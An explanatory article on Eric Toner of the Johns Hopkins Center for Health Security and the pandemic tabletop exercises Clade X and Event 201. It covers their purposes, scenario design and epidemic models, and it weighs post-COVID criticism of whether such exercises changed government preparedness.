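# Eric Toner on tabletop exercises as a tool for pandemic and biosecurity policy

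## Who is Eric Toner, and what does he say tabletop exercises are for?

Eric Toner is an American physician and a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group that works on epidemics and biological threats. He led the teams behind two tabletop exercises about pandemics, Clade X in May 2018 and Event 201 in October 2019. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. The fictional disease in Event 201 was caused by a new coronavirus that came from bats. COVID-19 surfaced in China about two months later, which is probably why many people outside public health have heard of the exercise.

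Toner began working on disaster preparedness as an emergency physician. In Virginia Medicine's *Eric Toner, MD ’78* (2022), an interview for alumni of his medical school, he recalled that he had planned to be a cardiologist until his residency changed his mind. He then took what he expected to be a one-year job in emergency medicine at St. Joseph Medical Center in Towson, Maryland, and stayed for 23 years. His administrative duties there included the disaster committee. That work grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after the SARS epidemic of 2003, until it took up half his working time. In 2004 he left clinical practice and joined the group that is now the Center to work on preparedness full-time.

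In 2003, during his hospital years, Toner led the creation of one of the country's first healthcare coalitions, according to *Eric Toner, MD*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's profile of him. The coalition brought together disaster staff from the five Baltimore County hospitals, the county health department and the county's emergency managers. It got them working together before a disaster in which they would need one another.

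The profile gives his current titles as Senior Scholar at the Center and Senior Scientist in the environmental health and engineering department of Johns Hopkins University's school of public health. The Center's undated staff page, *Our People*, also lists him. The profile describes him as "project director and principal designer" of both exercises, but he worked with others on each. The Center names 21 other people on the Clade X team, including Tom Inglesby, the Center's director, and its Event 201 page lists Crystal Watson and Tara Kirk Sell after Toner. Inglesby has made his own public statements about what the exercises were meant to do, and readers can't always assume that his statements, or the Center's, reflect Toner's views.

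### What counts as a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, staff write a fictional scenario in advance and reveal it in stages to the players, who make the decisions. The players talk through what they would do but don't carry out tasks such as moving boxes of masks or putting in intravenous lines. An audience may watch.

In a functional exercise, in the broad sense of the term, participants carry out the tasks, such as moving supplies or treating mock patients. Official American terms are more specific. The federal Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program recognizes seven types of exercise and sorts them into discussion-based and operations-based, as Cal Hospital Prepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* explains to hospital staff. NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, follows the federal scheme and uses "functional" only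 for tests of coordination and command between emergency centers, with no responders in the field. An exercise with crews and equipment on site is called "full-scale." *Exercise Descriptions*, from the federal emergency agency FEMA, adds that this type takes more support to run than any other.

The key distinction for understanding Toner's work is between discussing a response and carrying it out. A tabletop exercise can show what a health secretary would decide about a scarce vaccine and whether governors would accept that decision. It takes a functional exercise to test whether the trucks carrying the vaccine would arrive.

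Many tabletops are also much more modest than Toner's. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement*, a case study from South Korea, describes one that the spokesperson's office of the national disease control agency ran for itself. The office chose two diseases that spread in different ways, Ebola and avian influenza in humans, and circulated the scenarios two weeks ahead. The spokesperson chaired the discussion as a review meeting, while a "red team" looked for weak points in the response. The office wanted to find out whether its procedures worked at each alert level and who was responsible for what, and to list what needed fixing.

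On its web page for *Clade X*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security contrasts its own exercise with tabletops that test one organization's protocols. It describes the lessons of Clade X as education for leaders at the highest level of the US government, people who work on preparedness policy, and the public. An exercise about policy choices for senior leaders is called a high-level exercise. The ten Clade X players took roles such as Secretary of State and director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the exercise did not test any agency's manual.

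The difference matters for judging results. The Korean office can check in a month whether it has fixed its procedures. A high-level exercise succeeds only if someone with a budget or a vote, who may not have attended, later does something differently, which is much harder to trace.

### The exercises before Clade X

The Center was using tabletop exercises before Toner joined. It began in 1998 as the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, and on June 22–23, 2001, when Toner was still working in Towson, it and three other organizations staged Dark Winter, which depicted a smallpox attack on the United States through three simulated National Security Council meetings. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page credits the design to Tara O'Toole and Inglesby of the Hopkins group, with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of the ANSER institute. Atlantic Storm, a mock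 summit of transatlantic leaders facing a bioterrorist attack, followed on January 14, 2005. The next exercise listed in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tabletop Exercises* is Clade X, thirteen years later. Inglesby and Larsen also worked on Clade X.

### What Toner says the exercises are for

Toner gave his fullest pre-COVID-19 account of his aims in *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, published on December 11, 2019, by Contagion, an infectious disease news outlet. This was eight weeks after Event 201 and before the world had heard of the new virus, so hindsight cannot have influenced what he said. He described several purposes, which don't all work in the same way.

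The first is teaching. "Our exercises are primarily educational tools," Toner told Contagion. That means they are not forecasts, or experiments whose results the organizers are waiting to learn. When reporters went back to the death toll in Event 201 after COVID-19 arrived, he said in Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* that the exercise's disease model was "relatively crude" and was meant only to "tee up some discussion".

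Dark Winter shows how much the aim of teaching can shape a scenario. In *Unprepared*, his book on global health emergencies, the social scientist Andrew Lakoff calls the exercise a "pedagogical tool" for officials. To decide how fast smallpox would spread, its designers looked at 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. By Lakoff's account, they chose the rate from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because it would produce a cascading crisis, rather than for its likelihood. With some 12 million doses of vaccine on hand, the players could not have averted disaster whatever they decided. A congressional committee later watched a video of the exercise, and when its chairman asked his staff how the country had finally got the outbreak under control, they told him it hadn't.

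Building in a bad ending would be rigging if the designers had offered it as evidence of how a real attack would go. It is easier to defend as teaching, since a scenario with enough vaccine would teach nobody about running out. But because the ending was an input, the audience can't conclude from it that a real attack would end the same way. The players contributed the arguments along the way, such as whether the president should take control of the National Guard from the states. Toner had no part in Dark Winter, and how much of this applies to his own exercises depends on how his team built them.

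His second purpose was to show policymakers, business leaders and public health organizations that a severe pandemic can disrupt a country as much as a national security event can, with economic and social damage on top of the illness. Lakoff writes that in the 1990s defense strategists were not used to thinking of disease as a security matter, and that people who worried about biological attack had to compete for attention with nuclear proliferation, the Y2K bug and the rise of China. Dark Winter got around this by including an attacker in its scenario. In Event 201 the virus came from nature, so the players had to take seriously a disaster that nobody had intended.

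In a June 2020 interview for the publisher Springer Nature's series *Research in the time of a pandemic* (2020), Toner called health agencies' pandemic planning "pretty thorough" but said that most of it assumed a mild to moderate pandemic, because planners thought a severe one too unlikely to deserve much attention. He said his two exercises had drawn attention to the economic, societal and policy consequences of a severe pandemic. He made this claim in hindsight, but it matches what he had told Contagion six months earlier.

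The third purpose is to get business and government working together before an epidemic forces them to. Toner reasoned that the expertise may be in the public sector while most of the resources are in private hands. He said the two sides do find ways to cooperate in a real epidemic, but that it is "never easy or particularly efficient", and he thought working more closely during the preparedness phase would improve the response. This aim fits Event 201, which brought together 15 leaders from business, government and public health and had the World Economic Forum as a partner. It fits Clade X poorly, since all ten of its roles were in government. Toner seems to be describing what the exercises were for by late 2019 more than a constant aim. It is also the one purpose that an exercise could serve directly, if only a little, because the participants meet each other. Toner's Baltimore County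 coalition was based on a similar idea, but its members went on working together.

The fourth has to do with forgetting. Toner said that SARS, avian influenza and the 2009 influenza pandemic had all raised awareness, but that among policymakers and business leaders it "waxes and wanes". He then said that the response to the Center's exercises had been encouraging. This implies fairly clearly, though he didn't say it outright, that an exercise can renew awareness when there hasn't been a recent outbreak. On this view exercises have to be repeated, because their effect fades as an outbreak's does. Toner said each one takes more than a year to prepare and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought the benefits extended beyond a single disease, since preparing for a natural pandemic also helps with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release.

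### The argument underneath

These purposes rest on Toner's view that planning does the most good before a severe pandemic, and that there are few options once one is under way. He made this argument to Katie Pearce for a November 2019 article in the Johns Hopkins Hub, the university's news site.

The Dark Winter scenario covered about two weeks, but according to the Center's page on the exercise, restarting smallpox vaccine production would take at least 24 to 36 months. Even a president who responded perfectly from the first day of such an outbreak would have only the doses, hospital beds and trained staff that someone had decided to fund years earlier. The decisions that count are therefore made when there is no outbreak, by people with plenty of other things to pay for. High-level exercises are meant to persuade those people to prepare without the help of an emergency.

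The step about timing looks sound, at least for anything that takes a long time to make or build. The step about persuasion is weaker, and Toner himself has supplied some of the best evidence against it. Asked in 2022 why hospitals had ignored some 15 years of his warnings, he told Virginia Medicine that people tend to believe terrible things happen to others. An exercise might correct that kind of mistake. But his second reason was that a hospital chief executive with a million dollars has to choose between preparing for an event that may never come and building the parking garage that a new cancer unit needs. "I would vote for the parking garage," Toner said, and he acknowledged that this choice was not irrational, though eventually the gamble fails.

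If that is right, ignorance is only part of the problem. The executive in his example could sit through Clade X, believe all of it, and still build the garage, because preparing would come out of this year's budget, while the benefit may not arrive until someone else has the job. Education changes what leaders believe, but it doesn't on its own change what they gain or lose by acting on it.

The case for high-level exercises therefore assumes that leaders, once persuaded, will act, though organizers seldom argue for this assumption. The Center's description of Clade X comes close to stating it when it refers to problems that "sufficient political will and attention" could solve. Inglesby told ABC News (2020) in the first weeks of the COVID-19 emergency that the team had wanted to "propel people to want to make change". Toner had already seen people want change without following through, after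 a real attack had drawn their attention. He recalled that in 2001 and early 2002 everyone was sure disaster preparedness would be a top priority, but a couple of years later its funding had fallen by half.

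## How were Clade X and Event 201 designed to inform leaders?

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, funded both of Toner's exercises. Each took a year or more to prepare. Clade X lasted one working day, May 15, 2018, in a Washington hotel ballroom, and Event 201 lasted three and a half hours in New York on October 18, 2019. Staff had therefore settled most of what would shape the discussion before the players arrived.

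### From policy questions to a story

Inglesby wrote in an article for the World Economic Forum that every difficult issue in Clade X came from actual recent events, many of them from the Ebola epidemic of 2014. During that epidemic, the United States came very close to shutting down air travel from the affected West African countries, according to *The Terrifying Lessons of a Pandemic Simulation*, Arts House's repost of a New Yorker report by a writer who attended the exercise. Clade X included the question of whether to shut down air travel, along with who should enforce a quarantine, whether to pull troops and diplomats out of countries whose hospitals were failing, and who should get the first doses of a scarce vaccine.

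The scenario had to raise these questions in a believable order. PreventionWeb's *Clade X exercise*, a summary of the exercise documents, describes the scenario as a mixture of past events and "well-researched fictional elements". Clade X, a fictional new respiratory virus, breaks out in Frankfurt and Caracas. It infects American service members at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, which gives the Secretary of Defense a stake in the first meeting. Then it reaches a small college in Massachusetts, which raises the question of quarantine. Jordan, an ally weakened by the outbreak and under terrorist attack, asks for American troops. Partway through, the players learn that an extremist group released the virus on purpose. The writers modeled this group on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995.

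The details of Clade X drew on a good deal of research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists 22 fact sheets for the exercise, on subjects such as ventilator stockpiles, emergency legal powers, the record of fever screening, and American trade and travel with Venezuela. Inglesby wrote that the scenario was possible and well grounded in science, but he didn't present it as the most likely pandemic.

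### The model and the two death tolls

An epidemic model determined how many people were sick or dead at each stage of the story. According to Inglesby, the Clade X model drew on data from the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the influenza pandemic of 2009. The fictional virus was about as lethal as SARS, killing roughly 10 percent of those infected, and about as contagious as flu, though it spread more slowly. Nobody was immune to it, and there was no effective vaccine or drug.

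Press reports gave two death tolls for Clade X, 150 million and 900 million. Toner explains the difference in Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*. By the end of the one-day exercise, which represented 20 months of the outbreak, 150 million people had died worldwide. The 900 million figure was Toner's answer to a hypothetical question about how many might die if efforts to make a vaccine kept failing, but several headline writers reported it as the result of the exercise. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's news release *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies* (2018), the 150 million die "within a year", but the reporters who covered the day agree on 20 months.

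The larger figure, 900 million deaths, is more than 10 percent of the world's population, so a virus that kills 10 percent of the people it infects couldn't cause that many deaths even if it infected everyone. The death rate would also have to rise. That could happen once hospitals were overwhelmed, and Inglesby described death rates rising at that point in the scenario. Still, 900 million is best read as close to an upper limit. The 750 million deaths between the two figures all depend on whether a vaccine arrives, which was the lesson the Center most wanted leaders to take away.

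### Putting people with experience in the chairs

The ten players played advisers whom the National Security Council had convened for a fictional president. Most had held high office, and some had held almost the same job as the one they played. Julie Gerberding, who played the director of the CDC, had run the agency from 2002 to 2009. Jim Talent, a former Republican senator, played the Secretary of Defense. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, played the majority leader, and Susan Brooks, a sitting congresswoman from Indiana, played herself. Real National Security Council meetings don't include members of Congress, but their presence added electoral pressure to the discussion.

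These players knew from experience how such meetings go, and an audience of officials had reason to listen to them. But they were not a neutral sample. Tara O'Toole, who played the Secretary of Homeland Security, had helped design Dark Winter. The tenth player was Inglesby himself, who questioned the others as national security adviser. Such a group can show how informed people argue about a pandemic, but is less useful for predicting how a cabinet with no background in the subject would behave. Beth Cameron, a former National Security Council official in the audience, pointed out that the country had such a cabinet at the time.

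The day ran in four segments. In each, the players watched mock news broadcasts from a fictional channel called GNN, heard briefings from Center staff and then had to advise the president. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2018) show one such sequence. After a GNN update, staff explained that a federal quarantine in Massachusetts would require the government to supply food and water, provide medical care, arrange due process for the people it confined, bring in the National Guard or federal marshals, and decide how much force they could use. Staff added that a federal mass quarantine would be unprecedented. The players then had to advise whether the president should take control of enforcing the quarantine.

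Listing the practical burdens before asking the question makes it harder for players to answer vaguely. A player who favors the quarantine also has to accept the use of force. Listing the burdens also gives the staff a lot of influence, because they choose which ones to include.

The players did not know the plot in advance and could do little to change it. In *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*, Sun (2018) reported for The Washington Post that an offstage president repeatedly overrode their consensus advice for short-term political reasons. This was realistic enough, and it let the writers move the script to its next crisis whatever the players decided. "We didn't want to have a Disney ending," Inglesby told Sun. He wrote elsewhere that the catastrophe resulted from a lack of long-term investment, not from bad choices by the players.

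Toner told Business Insider that "we learned" that even experienced and dedicated officials have trouble with such a crisis, because "we don't have the systems we need". The players' difficulties were real and visible, but the death toll doesn't measure them because the script set it, as in Dark Winter.

### The travel-ban debate

The first big decision shows how well the method can work. About a month into the outbreak, there were some 400 confirmed cases, and Australia, China and South Africa had restricted flights from Germany and Venezuela. A bipartisan group of senators wanted the United States to do the same, and 65 percent of the public agreed in a fictional poll. Inglesby asked the participants what their priorities should be.

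The health experts opposed closing the borders. O'Toole said a ban would "achieve nothing except for diverting resources from real problems". Gerberding worried about supply chains, because most of the country's protective equipment came from abroad. Talent said that if the president didn't seem to be acting vigorously, members of Congress would "start firing from the Hill".

According to the report that Arts House reposted, even the players who had leaned toward a travel ban were willing to follow expert advice against it, but they didn't know how to defend that advice to the public. Talent said that telling the average American a ban wouldn't work "is not going to wash". He suggested telling people instead that a ban would make it harder for the government to keep them healthy. This was the same recommendation, but it started from what a frightened voter cares about, and the health experts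 among the players hadn't come up with it.

So the experts learned from the politicians, even though the exercise was meant to educate leaders. The lesson is also relevant to the parking-garage problem that Toner described. An official who believes the advice may still not act on it if doing so looks like political suicide, and a better public argument reduces the political risk a little. Epidemiologists writing a briefing would probably have missed this, because nobody in Talent's position would have been there to object.

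The debate could not establish whether the experts were right about travel bans. Talent, an experienced politician, offered a promising idea about communication, but nobody tried his wording on voters, so it still needs testing.

Values came up again later in the day. The players objected strongly to a plan to give scarce vaccine to essential workers, including members of Congress and business leaders, before children and pregnant women. They also agreed unanimously that the United States should keep supporting its allies in the Middle East, although 80 percent of the fictional public thought the mission to Jordan was a bad idea. Inglesby said afterward that players had several times rejected an option as inconsistent with American values, and that public-health debates don't always reach that level.

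### An audience beyond the table

Clade X's ten players were mostly out of office and couldn't change much by themselves, but nearly 150 invited guests watched the exercise. Sun reported that they included officials from the White House, Congress, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies. Inglesby told her that he wanted to give new decision-makers in the Trump administration "experiential learning". Anyone else could watch on Facebook. As far as Inglesby knew, it was the first such exercise that the public could watch live.

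Between July and November 2018, the team presented Clade X to people who had missed it, including congressional staff, the CDC and a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Center, NTI (a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats) and two global health organizations also ran a shortened version for congressional staff. NTI's *Risky Business* gives its purpose as showing "the need for continued support" for work against infectious disease. That is a reasonable aim for advocacy, but it means the hosts had chosen the conclusion before anyone played. Inglesby led another version at CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Clade X pandemic simulation exercise* again lists Brooks among the players, along with Congressman Ami Bera and others.

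### What Event 201 did differently

The Center ran Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The name comes from an estimate that the world sees about 200 epidemic events a year, and a severe pandemic would be the 201st. The format resembled Clade X's, with staff briefings, about 130 guests, a livestream and more news from GNN. Gizmodo's *We're Not Ready for the Next Pandemic* notes that the GNN coverage included talking heads.

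Event 201 brought together a different group of 15 players, including executives from Marriott, UPS, Lufthansa and Johnson & Johnson, a representative of Singapore's monetary authority, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, also took part. They sat as a fictional international pandemic board, whereas the Clade X players had acted out a version of a real institution. Their discussions covered medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), then trade and travel, finance, and communications. The travel-ban argument from Clade X now had its own session, and so did misinformation, which Clade X participants had said deserved more attention.

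In *Event 201*, an exercise from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a fictional disease called CAPS begins on pig farms in Brazil. It spreads quickly in the crowded, low-income neighborhoods of South American megacities, and air travelers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. The writers ruled out a vaccine in the first year and allowed only a drug that helps the sick but does little to limit the spread. The disease kills 65 million people in 18 months.

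*Event 201 Model* (Rivers, 2019) describes how Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist on the Center's team, produced the numbers. She divided the population into six groups by stage of infection and used differential equations to calculate how people moved from one group to the next. After the first outbreak in the model, she seeded 300 of the world's largest cities with one to four imported cases each, adding cities faster as time went on. She ran the model for each city in turn, drawing the settings at random from realistic ranges. The basic reproduction number, which is how many people one case infects when nobody is immune, averaged 1.7 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 across the cities. Half of those infected had a mild illness and recovered. The other half became severely ill, and on average 14 percent of them died, or 7 percent of everyone infected.

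At that rate, 65 million deaths imply about 930 million infections, or roughly one person in eight worldwide. Rivers counted only the cities in the model, which explains why this share seems low for a disease to which everyone is susceptible. She called the numbers conservative for that reason, and because the reported cases left out mild illness. Leaving out mild illness lowers only the case counts, because none of the mild cases were fatal.

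One assumption, however, tends to raise the toll. Rivers noted that models of this type don't account for people changing their behavior during an outbreak, which tends to slow the spread. The toll therefore omits deaths beyond the big cities but includes some deaths within them that precautions would have prevented. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The scenario text also doesn't quite fit the model. It has the pandemic continuing until there is a vaccine or 80 to 90 percent of the world has been exposed, but in the simplest textbook model a reproduction number of 1.7 leads to about 69 percent infected. These problems don't matter much because Toner wanted the numbers only to start a discussion.

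### Where the recommendations came from

At the end of Clade X, the Center presented six goals for the United States: the ability to make vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months, a strong global health security system, a robust national public health system, a plan for using all of the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe, an international strategy for research that could increase pandemic risks, and a national security community that is ready for infectious disease.

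The timing suggests that the team had written most of this beforehand. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the goals in a news release on the day of the exercise. The recommendations were finished before staff began summarizing the players' unscripted discussion, which the Center said in the same release they would do over the coming weeks.

The Center said openly that Clade X was meant to illustrate the policies the country would need, so the exercise can't count as independent evidence for them. Staff wrote a scenario in which no vaccine arrives for 20 months, then recommended making vaccines faster. Talent agreed that the country had to "go from bug to drug faster". He may well be right, but the case for it has to rest on what the Center knew before the exercise.

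Event 201 is less clear-cut. Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?*, a report from the room, has both the Center and the players presenting ideas at the end, with the players "generally" supporting the Center's. The final text came later, since one of its references has an access date of December 5, seven weeks after the exercise. In it the three host organizations jointly made seven proposals:

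- Governments and companies should agree in advance on how to use corporate resources such as logistics networks.
- International stockpiles of medical countermeasures should grow.
- Countries should keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic.
- Governments should pay for more capacity to develop and manufacture vaccines, drugs and tests.
- Business leaders should lobby for preparedness.
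- International organizations should give priority to reducing the economic damage.
- Governments and media companies should prepare to counter false information.

In the scenario, Freethink reported, some governments went from suppressing misinformation to suppressing their political opponents. In their last proposal, the hosts still asked media companies to make sure that "false messages are suppressed", and they proposed no safeguard against that kind of abuse.

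Both lists omit the ideas that the players seem to have influenced most. Sun found that the Clade X players all agreed that one senior official, ranking above the agencies and with access to the president, needed to coordinate the response. Five months into the fictional crisis, Daschle complained, "I still can't tell you who's in charge." The real White House official responsible for leading a pandemic response had left only days before the exercise. The six goals, as the Center listed them that day, do not include such a post.

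After Event 201, most of the players agreed that the world needed a new body to take charge in a pandemic, connected to the World Health Organization (WHO) but not part of it, according to Axios' *What pandemic prep experts have learned from this coronavirus so far*. Toner supported the idea, saying the WHO's constraints made it necessary to have a separate coordinator with "political heft" and some authority over both the public and private sectors. The exercise's design may have encouraged this conclusion, since the players had just spent a morning acting as a similar imaginary board. The proposal was specific and had support from business and government, but the seven joint recommendations don't include it. Toner told Axios that COVID-19 interrupted a plan to work out over the following year how such a body might operate.

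## Did the exercises fail, given what happened in COVID-19?

Since 2020, people have made three complaints about pandemic exercises, with much stronger evidence for some than for others. Some claim that Event 201 predicted COVID-19, or was even used to plan it. Journalists and other specialists have listed what the scenarios left out. The most damaging complaint is that governments took part in two decades of exercises and still weren't ready.

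### Did Event 201 predict or plan the pandemic?

In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*, dated January 24, 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security denied that the hosts had made any prediction and pointed out that they had explicitly said they were not making one. The Center also did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people, because the inputs to its model were "not similar" to the real virus.

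COVID-19 differed greatly from the scenario. It surfaced in Wuhan rather than on Brazilian pig farms, and it killed a far smaller share of the people it infected than the scenario's 7 percent. A year after the exercise, the real death toll was a little over one million. Several vaccines arrived within the first year, which the scenario had ruled out.

Event 201 used a coronavirus and took place shortly before the pandemic, but a less famous exercise makes that coincidence look much less strange. On December 17, 2019, two dozen South Korean specialists worked through a scenario in which a family catches pneumonia on a trip to China, where an unidentified disease is spreading, The Japan Times (2020) reported. This was closer to what happened than anything in Event 201, and it came two weeks before Wuhan announced its outbreak. Lee Sang-won, who led the drill, called the match "blind luck" in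 Taipei Times (2020). He said that influenza and coronaviruses had caused the most trouble over the past 20 years, and that South Korea was already doing fairly well on influenza. Anyone designing a plausible pandemic scenario in 2019 therefore had few pathogens to choose from.

Toner explained the scenario similarly. A year after Event 201, he told Gizmodo that it was "a bit surreal" to see so many elements of the story come true, but that his team had included them because governments often make those mistakes in large epidemics. Gizmodo's reporter, who had attended the exercise, asked why anyone with a secret plan would reveal it in public months ahead.

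### What the scenarios missed

Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* (August 2020) credits the exercises with foreseeing leaky travel bans, shortages of medical equipment, misinformation, disorganization and a scramble for vaccines. In Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, power struggles between federal and state leaders slowed the response. In Clade X, half of the infected had few or no symptoms, so the virus spread unnoticed despite travel bans. The exercises got these problems right, but their writers had taken many of them from earlier epidemics, so the matches show a good knowledge of history more than foresight.

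Testing was the most concrete gap in the exercises. The CDC began shipping test kits to American health departments on February 6, 2020. Three days later, Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories received a flood of emails saying the kits didn't work. Other laboratories had been developing their own tests, but the Food and Drug Administration did not authorize any of them until February 29. Months earlier, Wroblewski had taken part in Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise about a new influenza that tourists bring back from China. She told Scientific American that testing was "often overlooked in these simulations".

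The exercises also assumed that leaders would use their health agencies. In March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings, and in July four of its former directors wrote that the Trump administration had silenced it and revised its guidelines. According to Scientific American, no simulation had explored what happens when a White House sidelines its public health agency. Clade X came closer than that suggests, because its simulated president kept overruling his advisers, but none of the Center's six goals dealt with a leader who ignores expert advice.

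Almost three years into the pandemic, the journalist Jacob Stern added in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* that the exercises had underestimated the importance of masks, the speed of vaccine development and the political backlash against both. He wrote that they had also failed to account for a series of new variants or how long the crisis could last.

Toner has reviewed his own record in several interviews. In April 2020 he told Axios that people had kept their distance, and hospitals had added capacity, to a degree his team had not envisioned. In October he told Gizmodo that measures to flatten the curve had worked "much better than expected", but that many governments "gave up on them too soon". His team had expected some disinformation from governments but underestimated how much. In The Ripon Forum, a year into the pandemic, he called the vaccines the country's greatest success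 and said he was disappointed, "to say the least", by the Trump administration's failure to follow public health guidance. When he remarked that most planning had assumed a mild or moderate pandemic, he was referring to health agencies' plans, not his own scenarios, which were severe.

By Toner's account, his team was too pessimistic about what the public could do and too optimistic about governments. The error about distancing seems more serious for an educational exercise. Event 201's disease model left out changes in people's behavior, so the players couldn't see distancing slow the spread. Nor could they learn from the model how much closing early gains or how much of that gain reopening early loses. Toner says governments later made the mistake of giving up too soon.

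Britain's exercises had a similar gap. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, no exercise in any of the UK's four nations had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, mandatory distancing or lockdowns. In 2016 officials ran Exercise Alice, about a dangerous coronavirus, and Exercise Cygnus, about pandemic influenza. Nobody in the health department or its public health agency combined the two scenarios and asked how the country might slow a disease as new as the coronavirus in Alice if it spread as widely as the influenza in Cygnus.

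It would be unfair to fault Toner for leaving out the variants, since no scenario can cover everything. But a designer in 2019 had good reason to include testing and distancing, even without knowing anything about COVID-19, because they matter in almost any respiratory epidemic.

### Why governments didn't act

Jeremy Konyndyk, then at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued that biosecurity specialists had prepared for the wrong part of an outbreak. He called containing the first few cases the opening game, and said the end game begins when there is a vaccine. In the "middle game" between them, a country needs enough health workers and supplies to test and treat people, trace their contacts and quarantine them. Scientific American found that Clade X and Crimson Contagion had both exposed a weakness in the middle game, but that the discussion afterward focused on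 vaccines.

This criticism is only partly fair to Clade X, since a robust public health system was one of its six goals. It fits Event 201 better, because the hosts' seven proposals left out the workers who trace contacts or staff testing sites. Toner seems to have moved toward Konyndyk's view, though he may not have been responding to him. In The Ripon Forum in 2021, he listed diagnostic testing, public health infrastructure, medical supply chains and disease surveillance as work still to do, but not vaccines.

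Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center and co-wrote the report on Atlantic Storm, had a different objection. She told Stern that many failings in COVID-19 happened because "we didn't functionally exercise enough of the capacities that we supposedly had". A tabletop discussion would not have revealed, for example, that a CDC test kit was faulty. Her complaint is about the mix of exercises more than about tabletops as such.

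A tabletop can do harm, though, if leaders take it as proof that someone is handling the problem. After Cygnus, the British government set up a board to fix what the exercise had exposed. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had found this "reassuring". The board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019, and its next meeting was on January 23, 2020.

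J. Stephen Morrison of CSIS went furthest, questioning whether simulations alone can ever get policymakers to fund public health, or whether people have to live through an epidemic first. His example was Taiwan, where more than 70 people died of SARS in 2003. The government then mapped out its emergency network and held outbreak exercises every year for 17 years. By August 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19.

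Morrison doesn't oppose exercises, since he had opened the repeat of Clade X at CSIS a year and a half earlier. His example also supports exercises as much as it undermines them. SARS gave Taiwan a motive to prepare, but a motive from 2003 would normally have faded by 2020. Annual practice may have kept the system working, which is close to what Toner hoped exercises could do between outbreaks. Taiwan's example doesn't show that an exercise can create that motive in a country that hasn't had an outbreak like SARS.

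Official reviews support the critics. The UK inquiry found that exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised the same problems, including testing, tracing, isolation and hospital capacity, and that the exercises and their reports had become "an end in themselves". In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 74 biological exercises involving more than one agency between 2009 and 2019. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) adds that the agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns in the results. GAO made 16 recommendations and later closed all of them as "no longer valid", because the committee meant to act on them had ceased to exist. Chris Currie of GAO had already said in Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018* that action to close the gaps often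 isn't taken, and that nobody tracks it later.

Government agencies ran these exercises themselves and had at least some power to fix the problems they found. The organizers of Clade X and Event 201 lacked that power, so getting their recommendations adopted was probably harder.

### The effects credited to Dark Winter and Clade X

The best-known claim of success concerns Dark Winter. Inglesby told Scientific American that the Center's early exercises, together with fresh memories of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks, encouraged Congress to act. According to the magazine, the government committed to a national supply of smallpox vaccine soon after Dark Winter, and Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006. Lakoff writes that Dark Winter's organizers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress.

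The vaccine contract, however, came nine months before Dark Winter. The CDC hired the company Acambis in September 2000 to make 40 million doses by 2004, according to a news release from the US health department, HHS (2001). In September 2001 the CDC raised the order to 54 million doses and moved delivery up to late 2002. CIDRAP's *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine* places that change after the September 11 attacks. So Dark Winter can't have started the purchase, and the attacks are the obvious reason for speeding it up. The exercise may still have helped make smallpox the threat officials had in mind that autumn, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the attacks. The 2006 law is even harder to credit to an exercise held five years earlier.

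Lakoff records one result that followed more directly from the exercise's logic. After Dark Winter, John Hamre, who ran CSIS, said the country would need many more exercises, and the surge in biodefense money paid for a nationwide program of them.

The repeat of Clade X on January 28, 2019, included people with actual power. Besides Representatives Brooks and Bera, CSIS lists Senator Todd Young, a senior CDC official and Robert Kadlec, the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness. Much of the discussion afterward was about renewing the 2006 preparedness act and paying for preparedness over several years. Congress renewed the act that June. But renewal was already on the agenda, and Brooks had played in the original Clade X, so at least one of the legislators hardly needed persuading. The exercise might have helped a little, but we can't tell from the sequence of events.

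Even Open Philanthropy, which gave the Center $16 million in 2017, was cautious about the Center's influence. It reviewed the Center's record before making the grant, and its *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes the Center's policy impact as strong around 2000, partly because the government was so focused on biological threats after the 2001 attacks. The funder saw "less clear evidence" of impact in the years since, which it blamed on tight funding, dependence on government contracts and weaker official interest. It also said it had not vetted the record exhaustively.

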